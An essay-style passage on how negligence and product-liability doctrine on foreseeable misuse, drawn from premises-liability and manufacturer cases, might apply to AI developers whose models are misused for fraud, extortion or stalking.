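The result in the taxi case depends on how one describes the accident. Anyone can foresee that a careless driver may kill a bystander. Nobody would predict that a stone would fall on someone during the removal of the taxi. The gang that used a chatbot to pose as stranded grandchildren presents the same difficulty, since a court could describe what it did in at least three ways:

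- **Very general:** someone will use the chatbot for something unlawful.
- **By class:** fraudsters will use it to write messages in the name of a relative in trouble.
- **Very specific:** this gang will write to this grandmother on 14 April and claim that her grandson has lost his passport in Lisbon.

The very general description is true of any useful tool, including the telephone, so it doesn't help the developer decide what to do. No one outside the gang could have foreseen the events in the very specific description. A plaintiff's lawyer will describe the events broadly, the developer's lawyer will describe them narrowly, and each will be right about whether the harm was foreseeable as described.

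There is no agreed rule for how specifically to describe a misuse. A sensible approach is to make the description just specific enough to show which precautions would help. From "messages in the name of a relative in trouble", a developer can work out what to test and what to train the model to refuse. Adding the grandmother's name and the lost passport would not change what the developer did. Abungu cites a similar principle from the law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that a rule about duty must be general enough to guide people in similar situations later.

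In Cardi's survey of American case law, which Abungu summarises, most courts that considered foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently considered general types of harm. A victim of an unfamiliar kind of misuse could therefore lose in many states before the court examined how careful the developer had been.

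### How much precaution is enough

Once harm is foreseeable, the developer still needs to know how much to do about it. The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Hand held that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and expressed his reasoning as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

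B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss that the accident would cause. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the more exact comparison is between what a precaution costs and the expected loss it prevents.

A hypothetical example from Ramakrishnan's separate argument about insolvency also shows how the formula works. A developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose among three sets of safeguards, each more expensive and more effective than the last.

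| Safeguards | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost of this step | Expected loss this step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | – | – |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step prevents far more loss than it costs, so the formula requires the comprehensive safeguards. If the catastrophe cost only $20 billion, the advanced safeguards would still be worth adding, because they would prevent $100 million in expected losses for an extra $40 million. The comprehensive safeguards would prevent another $80 million but cost an extra $150 million, so the developer could stop at the advanced ones and knowingly leave a 0.5% risk in place without being careless under the formula.

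The burden also includes what honest users lose. Ramakrishnan considers a model that is asked about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Refusing would withhold the information from someone planning to harm themselves, but also from a parent with a feverish child. Suppose that the comprehensive safeguards in the $200 billion example also blocked legitimate research worth $700 million. Adding them would then cost $850 million in all, more than the $800 million it would save, so the developer would not have to add them.

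Such results are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. A developer can use its own tests and complaints to estimate how often people use its chatbot for fraud, but nobody has a reliable frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened. Some scholars also reject comparing the cost of precautions with the cost of injuries. Keating, for example, argues that tort law should prevent physical injury as far as reasonably possible, even where that costs more than the injuries would. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and the formula is more useful as a guide to what they should weigh.

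A jury will probably also hear what other developers do. As Choi explains, following industry practice is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. But a reasonable developer does not have to adopt new research techniques until they are well established. He suggests that, while the field remains unsettled, courts might judge developers by their profession's customs, as they judge doctors. This would leave room for different approaches to safety, but it would also let developers largely set their own standard.

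### When someone else commits the crime

Courts now mostly refuse to treat a foreseeable crime as a superseding cause, meaning one that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. If a security guard falls asleep and a burglar breaks in, the guard's firm cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made sleeping on duty careless.

Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* states the general principle that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing or makes that wrongdoing possible. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, find this so obvious that they wonder why it needs a section of its own. In their example, Owen gives his car keys to Duncan, who he knows is very drunk, and Duncan runs down Petra. No court would doubt that Owen was careless towards Petra. They call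 this kind of wrong "negligent enabling".

AI developers may argue that a user's malicious prompts are a superseding cause. Choi is sceptical, because courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. He thinks a developer has a stronger defence if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. That defence is weaker for open-weight models if the retraining only removed the model's refusals, since developers know that users do this.

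Owen knew that Duncan was drunk, whereas a car dealer knows only that some customers will drive badly. Under the comment on section 19 about ordinary commerce of this kind, judges consider public policy before a jury hears such claims. The comment's examples include car sales, gun sales and an eye-catching roadside display. It is somewhat foreseeable that the display will distract a driver, who will then hit somebody. A judge may still find that the business owed no duty, because otherwise every effective shop sign could lead to a trial. However, the comment calls only for a review, and the business may still lose.

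A judge can refuse to recognise a duty even when harm is plainly foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that her husband had caught COVID-19 at work through his employer's carelessness and passed it on to her. The California Supreme Court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but held that employers owed no duty to their workers' households, because of the burden it would place on employers and the community. Unlike a finding of no breach, a no-duty ruling covers a whole category of claims, so it protects careless defendants as well as careful ones.

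### Whether breadth excuses a developer

Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to limit the duty of AI developers in many contexts, because the breadth of general-purpose models makes misuse harder to foresee and to insure against. He compares this with *O'Neil v. Crane*, a 2012 California case in which the court refused to hold makers of valves and pumps liable for asbestos in other companies' parts. The court ruled this way partly because a manufacturer could hardly insure against unknown hazards in everything people might use with its products.

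He gives the example of a university that takes a copy of a model and carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient receives the wrong diagnosis, the original developer should not be liable unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. More generally, he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early, by ruling that there was no duty or that no jury could find a breach. But a developer might be liable for a suicide if its model supplied the information and readily available monitoring would have detected strong signs of the user's distress.

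The argument from breadth is much less persuasive about familiar kinds of misuse than about misuse no one has yet thought of. A model that also writes sonnets and tax returns is no harder to test for fraud than one that writes only letters. Breadth adds to the total work of looking for misuse because there are more possibilities to check, but it doesn't make the known ones harder to foresee. Developers have already identified some of these themselves. In voluntary commitments published by the White House in 2023, leading companies agreed to test their models for misuse, including ways the models might make it easier to develop weapons.

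### Whether developers chose unpredictability

Abungu proposes making it easier for injured people to establish a duty. His proposal concerns AI agents that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, and it covers only personal injury, so it would not help a fraud victim whose loss was purely financial.

Developers often say that they cannot predict what such agents will do. Abungu replies that this unpredictability results from their own "abstraction choices", decisions about what to specify and what to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. The developer of an agent specifies a goal and lets the training process find a way to achieve it, because this produces better results than writing out every rule. Simpler, more transparent methods such as decision trees are usually less capable.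 He argues that a developer who has chosen performance over predictability should not be able to use the unpredictability as a defence.

Abungu proposes that judges treat broad categories of harm as foreseeable when they decide whether a duty exists: personal injuries caused by the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of an AI agent. A judge could refuse to recognise a duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The rules on breach and proximate cause would not change, so a developer could still win by showing that it had been careful. Abungu relies on this to answer the objection that his proposal would discourage useful innovation.

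Other objections concern the idea of choice. One is that if every leading developer uses the same opaque methods, those methods may be reasonable. Abungu answers that common practice can still be careless. He also gives companies little credit for researching how their models work, which he sees as a late attempt to fix a problem they created. A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows how to build a comparable general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so the real choice was between building an opaque one and not building one at all. But that choice can still make developers responsible, just as people who keep tigers cannot use the animals' unpredictability as an excuse.

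However, the argument about opacity applies better to malfunction than to misuse. When a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital, the criminal's plan is the main thing the developer could not predict, and even a perfectly transparent model would not have revealed it. Opacity matters to misuse mostly when it prevents the developer from finding out what its model can do.

Two other scholars favour broad categories. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a "capacious" concept of foreseeability, but at the stage of proximate cause, where it would not help a plaintiff whose claim had already failed for lack of a duty. By Abungu's account, Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) holds that a developer can be liable if it could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch shares Ramakrishnan's concern that full liability could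 discourage valuable work, but he would keep developers strictly liable and have insurance schemes or public subsidies absorb part of the cost.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that broad categories help to establish a duty but points out that they do not show how to divide the blame when a user, a developer and others have all contributed to the harm. In a misuse case, the criminal is usually the most blameworthy but may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

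### A known misuse and a novel one

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its records, and a patient dies because her surgeon cannot see that she is allergic to a drug. Cyberattacks are a known type of misuse that developers already test for. Ramakrishnan's point about breadth is little help to the agent's developer here, and the patient's death plainly falls within Abungu's categories.

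Breach is the harder question. The skill that lets an agent attack a hospital also lets the hospital's staff find and repair weaknesses. Ramakrishnan argues that as powerful models spread, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers, even if it makes some attacks possible. A jury would have to weigh that benefit against the risk and consider whether the developer could have kept most of the benefit while restricting access or monitoring accounts.

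The two scholars differ most over who should make this judgment. Ramakrishnan would let judges dismiss more claims early, which would spare careful developers the expense of a trial and the pressure to settle. Abungu would leave more claims to juries. An early dismissal may prevent the patient's family from seeing the results of the developer's internal tests, which could be the best evidence of whether the developer was careful.

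Suppose that an agent can use the shadows and paving in a photograph to work out where it was taken, and that nobody noticed this ability before release. A man gives the agent a picture that his former wife took outside her new flat. He finds her and attacks her. It is foreseeable that violent men will use technology to find women who have left them, but much less foreseeable that one will do it by having an agent analyse the shadows and paving in a photograph.

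Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest in cases like this, because the ability was discovered only after release. Under Abungu's proposal, the developer would owe the woman a duty, but she would not necessarily win. If the developer had tested widely for ways to locate and follow people and had reasonably missed this one, a jury should find no breach. If it had done no such testing, she would have a much better claim, but she would still have to prove that proper testing would have revealed the ability and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attack. A no-duty ruling would treat a developer that tested the same as one that did not, which is a good reason to decide such cases on breach, at least where someone has suffered physical injury.

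The ability would stop being novel soon after the attack became public. Every developer would then have reason to test its next model for it, and this developer would also have reason to add a safeguard to the model already in use. A report about one user can therefore change what a developer must anticipate from all the others. Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a landlord should have foreseen the first crime on a property.

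### Why the standard is not "all possible misuse"

Negligence law does not require a developer to anticipate every conceivable misuse. A jury must judge the developer by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. The developer may leave even a foreseeable risk in place if the burden of removing it would outweigh the benefit, and a judge may decide for policy reasons that there was no duty at all. Strict liability would not create a duty to anticipate all misuse either, because it would make the developer pay for harm without treating the failure to anticipate the misuse as a fault.

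A developer cannot avoid responsibility by failing to look for possible harm. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that whether anyone can foresee harm from an AI system depends largely on how diligently its creators investigate it, and that they currently have little incentive to do so. Negligence law compares the developer with a reasonable one, who would have run tests and acted on the results. If courts considered only what the developer actually expected, a company that ran no tests would have the best defence.

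## Whether a landlord must foresee the first crime

American courts have disagreed for decades about whether a business must protect people from a kind of crime that has never happened on its property. In a typical case, a stranger robs, rapes or shoots someone in a car park and the police never find the attacker. The victim sues the owner for providing too few lights, gates or guards, and the owner answers that it had no reason to expect an attack.

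People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect one another from third parties, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005). Courts make an exception for certain "special relationships", including those of a business with its customers and a landlord with its tenants. The business or landlord must take reasonable steps against foreseeable crime, so most of the argument is about how a victim can show that a crime was foreseeable.

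### Four tests of foreseeability

The Louisiana Supreme Court, in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1999), sorted the American decisions into four approaches:

- Under the specific harm test, the owner has no duty unless it knows that a particular attack is about to happen.
- Under the prior similar incidents test, the court looks at earlier crimes on or near the property, and asks how many there were, how recent they were and how closely they resembled this one.
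- Under the totality of the circumstances test, earlier crimes still matter, but so do the lighting, the layout, the neighbourhood and the type of business. An owner can have a duty even if nothing has happened there before.
- Under the balancing test, the court weighs how foreseeable and how serious the crime was against the burden of the precaution that the victim says the owner should have taken.

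The specific harm test is close to a pure duty to respond. The Louisiana judges called it somewhat outdated and noted that courts generally find it too restrictive. The prior similar incidents test also depends on notice, but it creates a wider duty, because after a few muggings the owner must guard against muggers it doesn't know about. In 1999 the totality test was the most common of the four.

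### "The first victim always loses"

One evening in March 1978, Mervyn Isaacs, an anaesthetist, was putting belongings in the boot of his car at a hospital in Pasadena when a gunman shot him in the chest. He lost a kidney. In the previous year or so, people had threatened others with knives and brandished a rifle in the emergency room across the street. The hospital had three guards on duty but none at this car park, and two of the lights that normally lit it were off. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, partly because Isaacs had not shown that similar crimes had happened before in a similar part of the property.

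The California Supreme Court reversed that decision unanimously in *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985) and made four objections to requiring prior similar incidents. Its main objection was that the rule discourages owners from making a place safer even when they know it is dangerous. The first victim always loses, while later victims of the same danger can recover. The court thought that no landowner should get "one free assault". (The one-bite rule for dogs is kinder to victims than this, since it does not require an earlier bite.)

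The court also considered the rule arbitrary, because nobody could state how similar, recent or near the earlier crimes had to be. In the court's view, the rule confused whether such a crime had happened before with whether a sensible person would expect it, and it kept too many cases from juries. The court therefore treated earlier incidents as helpful evidence but did not require them. Isaacs still had to persuade a jury that the hospital's security had been unreasonable.

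The Kansas Supreme Court followed in 1993 with *Seibert v. Vic Regnier Builders, Inc.* A robber had shot Betsy Seibert in the head in a shopping centre's underground car park at three in the afternoon. She cited four earlier crimes, all in the open-air parking areas: a theft from a car, an armed robbery and two attempted robberies. The trial judge admitted that he did not know where to draw the line, then ruled for the owner. He added that the attack would have been unforeseeable even if the garage had been unlit.

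The Kansas Supreme Court told the lower-court judge to reconsider the case under the totality test. It gave the example of someone who opens an all-night, badly lit car park in a dangerous part of a city. The law should not require a substantial number of customers to become victims before it treats the next crime there as foreseeable.

The same opinion limited the test. Thefts happen at almost every shopping centre, so the owner has a duty to provide security only if crime there is well above the norm or the circumstances show a high risk. The precautions must be affordable, and each circumstance must be relevant to the attack. Nobody knew where Seibert's attacker had come from, so the trial judge would have to consider whether the burned-out lights had made any difference. The court also disliked an expert calling the security "inadequate", because any security looks inadequate after a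 robbery.

### Ann M. and the cost of guards

In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court retreated from *Isaacs*. A man with a knife raped a woman, whom the court called Ann M., while she was working alone in a San Diego photo shop. The shop was in a strip mall with about 25 tenants, some of whom had complained about loiterers and, by her account, had asked the owner for walking patrols. She also cited bank robberies, purse snatchings and a man who pulled down women's trousers, but she could not show that the owner knew of any of these incidents. The owner routinely recorded violent crimes and had no record of any at the mall.

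The court found it hard to imagine any place open to the public where violent crime seems improbable. If that risk were enough to require guards, every landlord would in effect insure the public against crime. Guards are expensive, no one really knows how many it takes to deter a criminal, and requiring landlords to hire private police forces would also burden society. A victim who argues that the landlord should have hired guards must therefore show a high degree of foreseeability, and can rarely do so without earlier, similar violent incidents on the property. The court also said that judges, not juries, decide foreseeability when the question is whether a duty exists.

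Justice Mosk, who had joined the *Isaacs* opinion, protested that the majority was bringing back the test *Isaacs* had rejected. He was largely right about guards but wrong about cheaper precautions, because the court kept a principle *Isaacs* had endorsed, under which a victim needs to show less foreseeability if simple means could have prevented the harm. This principle calls for much the same comparison as the Hand formula, except that a judge makes it when deciding whether there is a duty.

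### The sliding scale at work

*Delgado* illustrates the end of the scale where precautions are easy to take. On a Saturday night in 1998, a guard at a bar in Turlock, California, saw Michael Delgado and a group of four or five men staring at one another and concluded that a fight was coming. He asked Delgado to leave. According to Delgado, nobody walked him to his car, and the guard who should have been in the car park was missing. The men followed him out, a dozen or more others joined them, and they fractured his skull.

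The California Supreme Court held that the few earlier fights at the bar were not enough to require it to provide guards. But one of its guards knew that an attack was imminent, so the bar had to take simple steps, such as trying to talk the men out of following Delgado or checking that the second guard was at his post. The specific harm test therefore still sets the minimum duty within the sliding scale, even for an owner whose property has no history of crime.

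Justice Kennard, dissenting, argued that the bar could not have foreseen an attack by so many people. The majority replied that the duty depends on the danger the guard saw, not on how bad the attack turned out to be. It also rejected the argument that a bar takes on a general duty to protect everyone merely by employing guards, since an owner might then avoid the duty by having none.

The California Court of Appeal's *Tan v. Arnel Management Co* (2009) concerned a precaution of moderate cost. In December 2002, a would-be carjacker shot Yu Fang Tan in the neck at the 620-unit apartment complex where he lived, leaving him quadriplegic. Tan had parked outside the complex's security gates because he could not find a space inside. His expert, a sociologist, identified three violent attacks by strangers in the ungated areas over the previous two years. One man slashed a guard's arm, robbers hit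 a tenant on the head, and someone beat another tenant's face until it bled heavily.

The court used a three-step method that the state's Supreme Court had approved in *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007). It identified the precautions Tan wanted, worked out how burdensome they were, and asked whether the attack was foreseeable enough to justify them. Tan wanted gates like the complex's existing ones, placed further forward, and a short extension of its fence. The existing gates had cost about $13,050. Gates need no continuing surveillance, and the expert testified that they deter violent strangers, who worry about escaping. The court held that three earlier attacks were enough to create a duty, although Tan would still have to prove that the gates would have prevented the shooting.

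In *Castaneda* itself, the California Supreme Court ruled for the landlord. A resident of a mobile-home park, injured in a shooting, argued that the owner should have hired guards, evicted gang members or refused to rent to them. The court found that two earlier incidents, a bullet that came in from outside and shots on a neighbouring property, were not enough to justify requiring guards or evictions. It also did not think that a duty to turn away suspected gang members would be fair or workable.

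### Eighty-three crimes next door

In *Posecai*, a man hiding under Shirley Posecai's car outside a Sam's Club store in Kenner, Louisiana, robbed her at gunpoint in daylight, taking jewellery worth almost $19,000. Over the previous six and a half years, there had been three robberies or similar offences on the store's property, compared with 83 at the thirteen restaurants, petrol stations and convenience stores on the same block.

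The trial judge ruled for Posecai, but the Louisiana Supreme Court adopted the balancing test and ruled against her. One of the three offences was the robbery of a delivery driver asleep behind the store after midnight, and another was a purse snatching, apparently by the victim's husband. Only the third, a mugging, resembled Posecai's, and the court considered that very little crime for a car park that so many customers used. It held that the store did not have to provide guards or even lesser security measures.

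Two judges agreed with the result but wrote separately. Justice Johnson preferred the totality test. Justice Lemmon pointed out that the company had found in a 1994 national survey that most crimes against its customers and employees happened in car parks. He still thought the company had acted reasonably at a store with almost no crime of its own.

The numbers mean little apart from the precaution at issue:

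| Case | Earlier incidents | Precaution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Isaacs* | Several armed threats nearby, none in that car park | Guards, lighting and cameras | Enough to go to a jury |
| *Seibert* | Four, in other parking areas | Lighting and other security | Trial judge to reconsider |
| *Ann M.* | None that the owner knew of | Patrols | No duty |
| *Posecai* | Three in six and a half years, one of them similar | Guards or lesser measures | No duty |
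| *Delgado* | A few fights | Guards | No duty |
| *Delgado* | An imminent fight that a guard foresaw | Simple steps to keep people apart | Duty |
| *Castaneda* | Two shootings, neither on the property | Guards or evictions | No duty |
| *Tan* | Three violent attacks in two years | Gates | Duty |

Courts also disagree about which precautions are cheap. *Posecai* lists cameras and better lighting among the lesser measures that require less foreseeability. In California, *Delgado* puts bright lighting and monitored cameras in the same class as guards, following *Sharon P. v. Arman* (1999). In that case, a man raped a woman in an underground garage where no crime had occurred for ten years. The court held that seven armed robberies at the bank upstairs did not make the attack foreseeable enough to require such measures.

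### What "similar" means

The trial judge in *Tan* had found the three earlier attacks too different because none involved a gun or an attempted carjacking. The California Court of Appeal replied that earlier incidents must be similar but need not be identical. It relied on its decision in *Claxton v. Atlantic Richfield Company* (2003), about a racially motivated attack at a petrol station. The trial judge in that case had dismissed the claim because no previous crime at the station was a hate crime, but the Court of Appeal held that the robbers' and attackers' motives made no difference. *Delgado* likewise rejected the argument that the victim needed evidence of an earlier "coordinated gang attack".

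The type of harm matters more. The *Tan* trial judge also excluded nearly 80 thefts of cars or from cars and garages, and the appeal succeeded without them. Advocate's *Third-party criminal activity and premises liability*, a summary for practising lawyers, notes that even robberies may not count as similar to a violent attack if no one was hurt. Courts applying the totality test are more willing to treat property crime as a sign that more serious crime will follow.

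Most states set no fixed limit on how long ago or how far away an earlier crime can have happened and still count as evidence of foreseeability. In *Isaacs*, the trial judge refused to hear evidence of incidents more than three years old. The California Supreme Court called that cutoff too arbitrary, because a nearly identical crime from five years ago may be better evidence than a different one from three years ago.

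These disputes raise the same problem as deciding how specifically to describe a misuse, and the same answer works fairly well. Two incidents are similar if the same precaution would have helped against both. A gate that deters a man with a knife will probably also deter a man with a gun, so the weapon should not decide the case.

### What each test encourages

The specific harm test gives an owner no legal reason to find out about danger and some reason to avoid learning of it. The prior similar incidents test gives owners a reason to act once crimes have occurred, and lets judges dismiss weak claims early. But if only incidents the owner actually knew about count, it also rewards owners who keep poor records.

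Georgia has recently moved in that direction. The Network for Public Health Law's *CVS Pharmacy, LLC v. Carmichael* describes a $42.75 million verdict for a customer shot by a robber outside a pharmacy. Employees had reported at least three violent crimes in two years and repeatedly asked head office for guards. FMG's *Georgia Supreme Court Issues an Important Decision on Negligent Security Claims* (2023) reports that the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed that year, in the same litigation, that foreseeability depends on the totality of the circumstances.

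The Georgia General Assembly then narrowed the rule in *SB 68*, which the governor signed on 21 April 2025, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Customers must now show that the owner had a "particularized warning" or actually knew of substantially similar incidents on the property, within 500 yards of it or by the same offender, according to the law firm WWHGD. A House committee's version of the bill defined such a warning as credible information about who would do what, where and when, which few victims could prove the owner had.

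The totality test gives owners the best reason to inspect a property before it opens, but leaves them unsure when they have done enough. The test can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Justice Kennard warned in *Delgado* that heavy security duties in poor areas raise prices there or drive businesses away.

Balancing avoids some of this by requiring cheap precautions early and expensive ones only after a record of trouble. A first victim will still usually lose if only guards could have prevented the crime. Victims therefore have a reason to argue that the landlord needed to take only modest precautions, and Tan's lawyers made clear that they were not asking for guards or monitoring.

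### A first and a third extortion scheme

Suppose a company releases a closed model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. In March a criminal uses it to imitate a man's daughter, phones him, claims to have kidnapped her and demands money. The man has a heart attack during the call. In May another criminal does the same to a different family, and the company hears of both schemes. In August a third caller poses as a corrupt policeman and threatens to beat a woman's brother unless she pays. The caller plays the brother's imitated voice begging for help, and she crashes her car on the way to the bank. The man and the woman both have physical injuries, so the limits on claims for financial loss do not apply. Suppose also that a court treats the company like a landlord.

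The specific harm test would help neither of them, because knowing about the schemes in March and May is different from knowing that a particular person is about to make a particular call. The August victim would have a claim only if, for example, the police had sent the company the third caller's account name the day before and the company had done nothing.

If the court required prior similar incidents, the man in March would lose, however easily the company could have expected the scheme. The woman in August could point to two earlier incidents. After *Tan*, the company would have only a weak argument that a kidnapping differs from a corrupt arrest, since all three callers imitated a relative's voice to frighten someone into paying. It would have a better argument if it followed *Posecai* and compared the number of crimes with the number of customers, since two schemes among ten million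 recordings is a very low rate.

Under the totality test, the man in March has a reasonable chance. California judges have described all-night shops and parking garages as an "especial temptation" to criminals, and a model that imitates real people's voices could be one too. A court could also consider how little audio the model needs, whether the company asked for any proof of the speaker's consent, and how criminals had already used other companies' models.

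A court applying a balancing test would first ask what the company should have done. If it should have required the person whose voice is being copied to read a random sentence aloud, the burden is small and the man in March has a good claim. If employees should have listened to every recording, the burden on the company and on its users' privacy is enormous, and even the two earlier schemes would probably not justify it. Those schemes might justify a more limited precaution in the case of the woman in August, such as having staff review recordings that mention a ransom.

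### Where a model is unlike a car park

A landlord controls one place, where crimes are fairly rare and past crimes help predict later ones. A developer may serve millions of people at once, so the third extortion scheme could come an hour after the first. Common types of misuse would nearly always have prior incidents, so for them the prior similar incidents test would come close to a duty to anticipate. A simple count of incidents would also be less useful to a court than it is for a car park, so the court would need to know how often the misuse happened and how badly it hurt people.

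Location also matters much less for AI. Courts are cautious about crimes elsewhere because the danger varies from street to street. In *Ann M.*, the California Supreme Court left open whether violence at a very similar business next door might be enough to make a crime foreseeable, and Georgia's limit is 500 yards. One California decision, approved in *Isaacs*, went further and treated frequent night-time robberies at other 7-Eleven shops as evidence of what could happen at one of them. That approach suits AI better. Misuse of a rival's product is relevant if that product can do the same thing, wherever the rival has its offices, and a criminal whose account one company closes can open another elsewhere the same afternoon. By the time someone first misuses a new voice model for extortion, its developer has probably had the chance to learn from the same crime committed with other companies'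 models.

Another difference is that Isaacs and Tan were on the defendant's property, whereas the man in March had probably never heard of the company whose model imitated his daughter, so he would have trouble establishing a special relationship with it. He may not need one. The rule that nobody has to protect strangers from third parties covers people who merely fail to help, and a company that supplies the means of imitating a voice does more than a landlord who leaves a car park unlit.

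## Foreseeable misuse of products

A company that supplies a voice model is more like a manufacturer than a landlord. Product liability law has long required manufacturers to design and label their goods for foreseeable misuse, even if no accident has happened yet. Courts readily apply this duty to users' mistakes but are much more reluctant to apply it to their crimes.

### Safer designs and warnings

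A ladder with one cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, but if every ladder of that model wobbles, the model has a design defect. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A product is also defective if it lacks reasonable warnings about a foreseeable risk. A maker that can reasonably design out a danger should do so rather than just warn about it.

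Ramakrishnan points out that the design test is close to negligence, even though this liability is called strict. Under the California jury instruction he quotes, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. The main difference from negligence is that once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than its consumers would expect.

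For an AI model, the alternative design would often be the same model with another safeguard. For example, a voice model could require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before it copies the voice. The argument would then be about whether the safeguard was feasible at release and how much it would have inconvenienced honest users.

### The cologne and the candle

In June 1969, 15-year-old Randy Williams tried to scent a lit candle in Maryland by pouring Fabergé cologne onto it, just below the flame. The fire burned her friend Nancy Moran, who was standing nearby. The cologne was 82% alcohol and could ignite at about room temperature. Fabergé printed a flammability warning on the spray version but not on the bottle.

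Fabergé argued that it could not have foreseen anyone pouring its cologne on a lit candle, and it had sold the cologne for 27 years without an accident. The trial judge set aside the jury's verdict for Moran, but the Maryland Court of Appeals reinstated it in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975). The court held that Fabergé had to foresee only the "general field of danger" that included the accident, not the particular accident itself. People keep both cologne and flames at home, and someone at a dressing table might just as easily knock the bottle onto a candle. A warning would have required only a few more words on the label.

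The court acknowledged that the duty has limits, citing an older Restatement under which the maker of a chair should expect someone to stand on it, but a shoemaker need not plan for a customer who insists on a size too small. Judge O'Donnell, dissenting, accepted the general rule but pointed out that some manufacturers in earlier cases had much clearer warnings of danger. One knew that 32 young children had drunk its furniture polish and that ten of them had died. The majority did not require evidence of earlier injuries, so the first person hurt by a dangerous product can win.

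### The fertiliser and the bomb

In February 1993 terrorists exploded a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued the companies that had allegedly made the fertiliser in the bomb. According to its complaint, the danger was well known. Anti-war protesters had used the same kind of fertiliser to bomb a University of Wisconsin building, several European countries had restricted it, and Peru had banned sales in 1992 after a series of attacks. In 1968 an inventor had patented a way to stop ammonium nitrate fertiliser from detonating by adding 5–10% of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. Anyone could use the process free of charge from 1985.

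In *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the case before any evidence was heard. The court reasoned that the fertiliser was harmless until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and that manufacturers have no duty to prevent a crime entirely foreign to the product's purpose. It also held that the terrorists' own acts broke the chain of causation, and that scattered attacks over thirty years showed only a remote possibility of such a bombing.

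That last reason is hard to accept, since governments had already passed laws against this danger. The trial judge had said he could not believe a jury would reject the claim. The decision makes more sense as a judgment about policy. The court relied partly on a New Jersey case that made fairness, "not foreseeability alone", the test of duty. It also cited New York cases that deny a duty even when the crime is foreseeable. In one of them, a criminal had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, and the manufacturer was not liable even though someone had tampered with Tylenol capsules in the same way four years earlier.

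### Mistakes, crimes and removed safeguards

Both precautions were cheap, but Randy Williams made a mistake and the bombers committed a crime. The distinction has some practical basis, because a warning can help a user who wants to avoid an accident, whereas a bomber who reads that fertiliser can explode learns nothing new. Only a different design, or some control over who gets the product, is likely to stop a criminal. The Port Authority argued that the companies should have told distributors to check that buyers had a lawful purpose, but the Third Circuit found no case that supported such a duty. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be checking customers before giving them access to a dangerous ability.

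*Arcadian* would still be useful to a developer whose model had helped someone build a weapon, but less so in some other cases. The court emphasised that the fertiliser companies had no control over their product once they had sold it, whereas the developer of a closed model handles every request. A fraudster also does not need to alter a chatbot to make it write persuasive messages, because that is one of its intended uses.

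Open-weight models raise the question of altered products more directly, because users can remove their safeguards. As the Third Circuit explained, New York's highest court has held that a machine's maker is not liable for an injury caused by the removal of its safety guards, even if the removal was foreseeable. New Jersey courts have held makers liable for alterations that were objectively foreseeable and that the maker could have guarded against. A developer that released an easily altered model might therefore have a good defence in New York but a weaker one in New Jersey.

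### Risks that nobody could have known

A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the risk when it sold the product. The Restatement limits liability for design and warnings to foreseeable risks, but it treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. The developer of the agent that located a woman from the shadows in a photograph is therefore in much the same position as under negligence law.

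### Duties after the sale

Section 10 of the same Restatement adds a duty that begins after the sale. A seller must issue a warning if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
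- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This is product law's notice rule, though it is somewhat broader than a rule based on actual reports because it also covers what a company "should know." It adds to the duty to anticipate misuse and does not replace it. If a company sells a badly designed heater in January and warns its customers in June, someone burned in February can still sue over the design.

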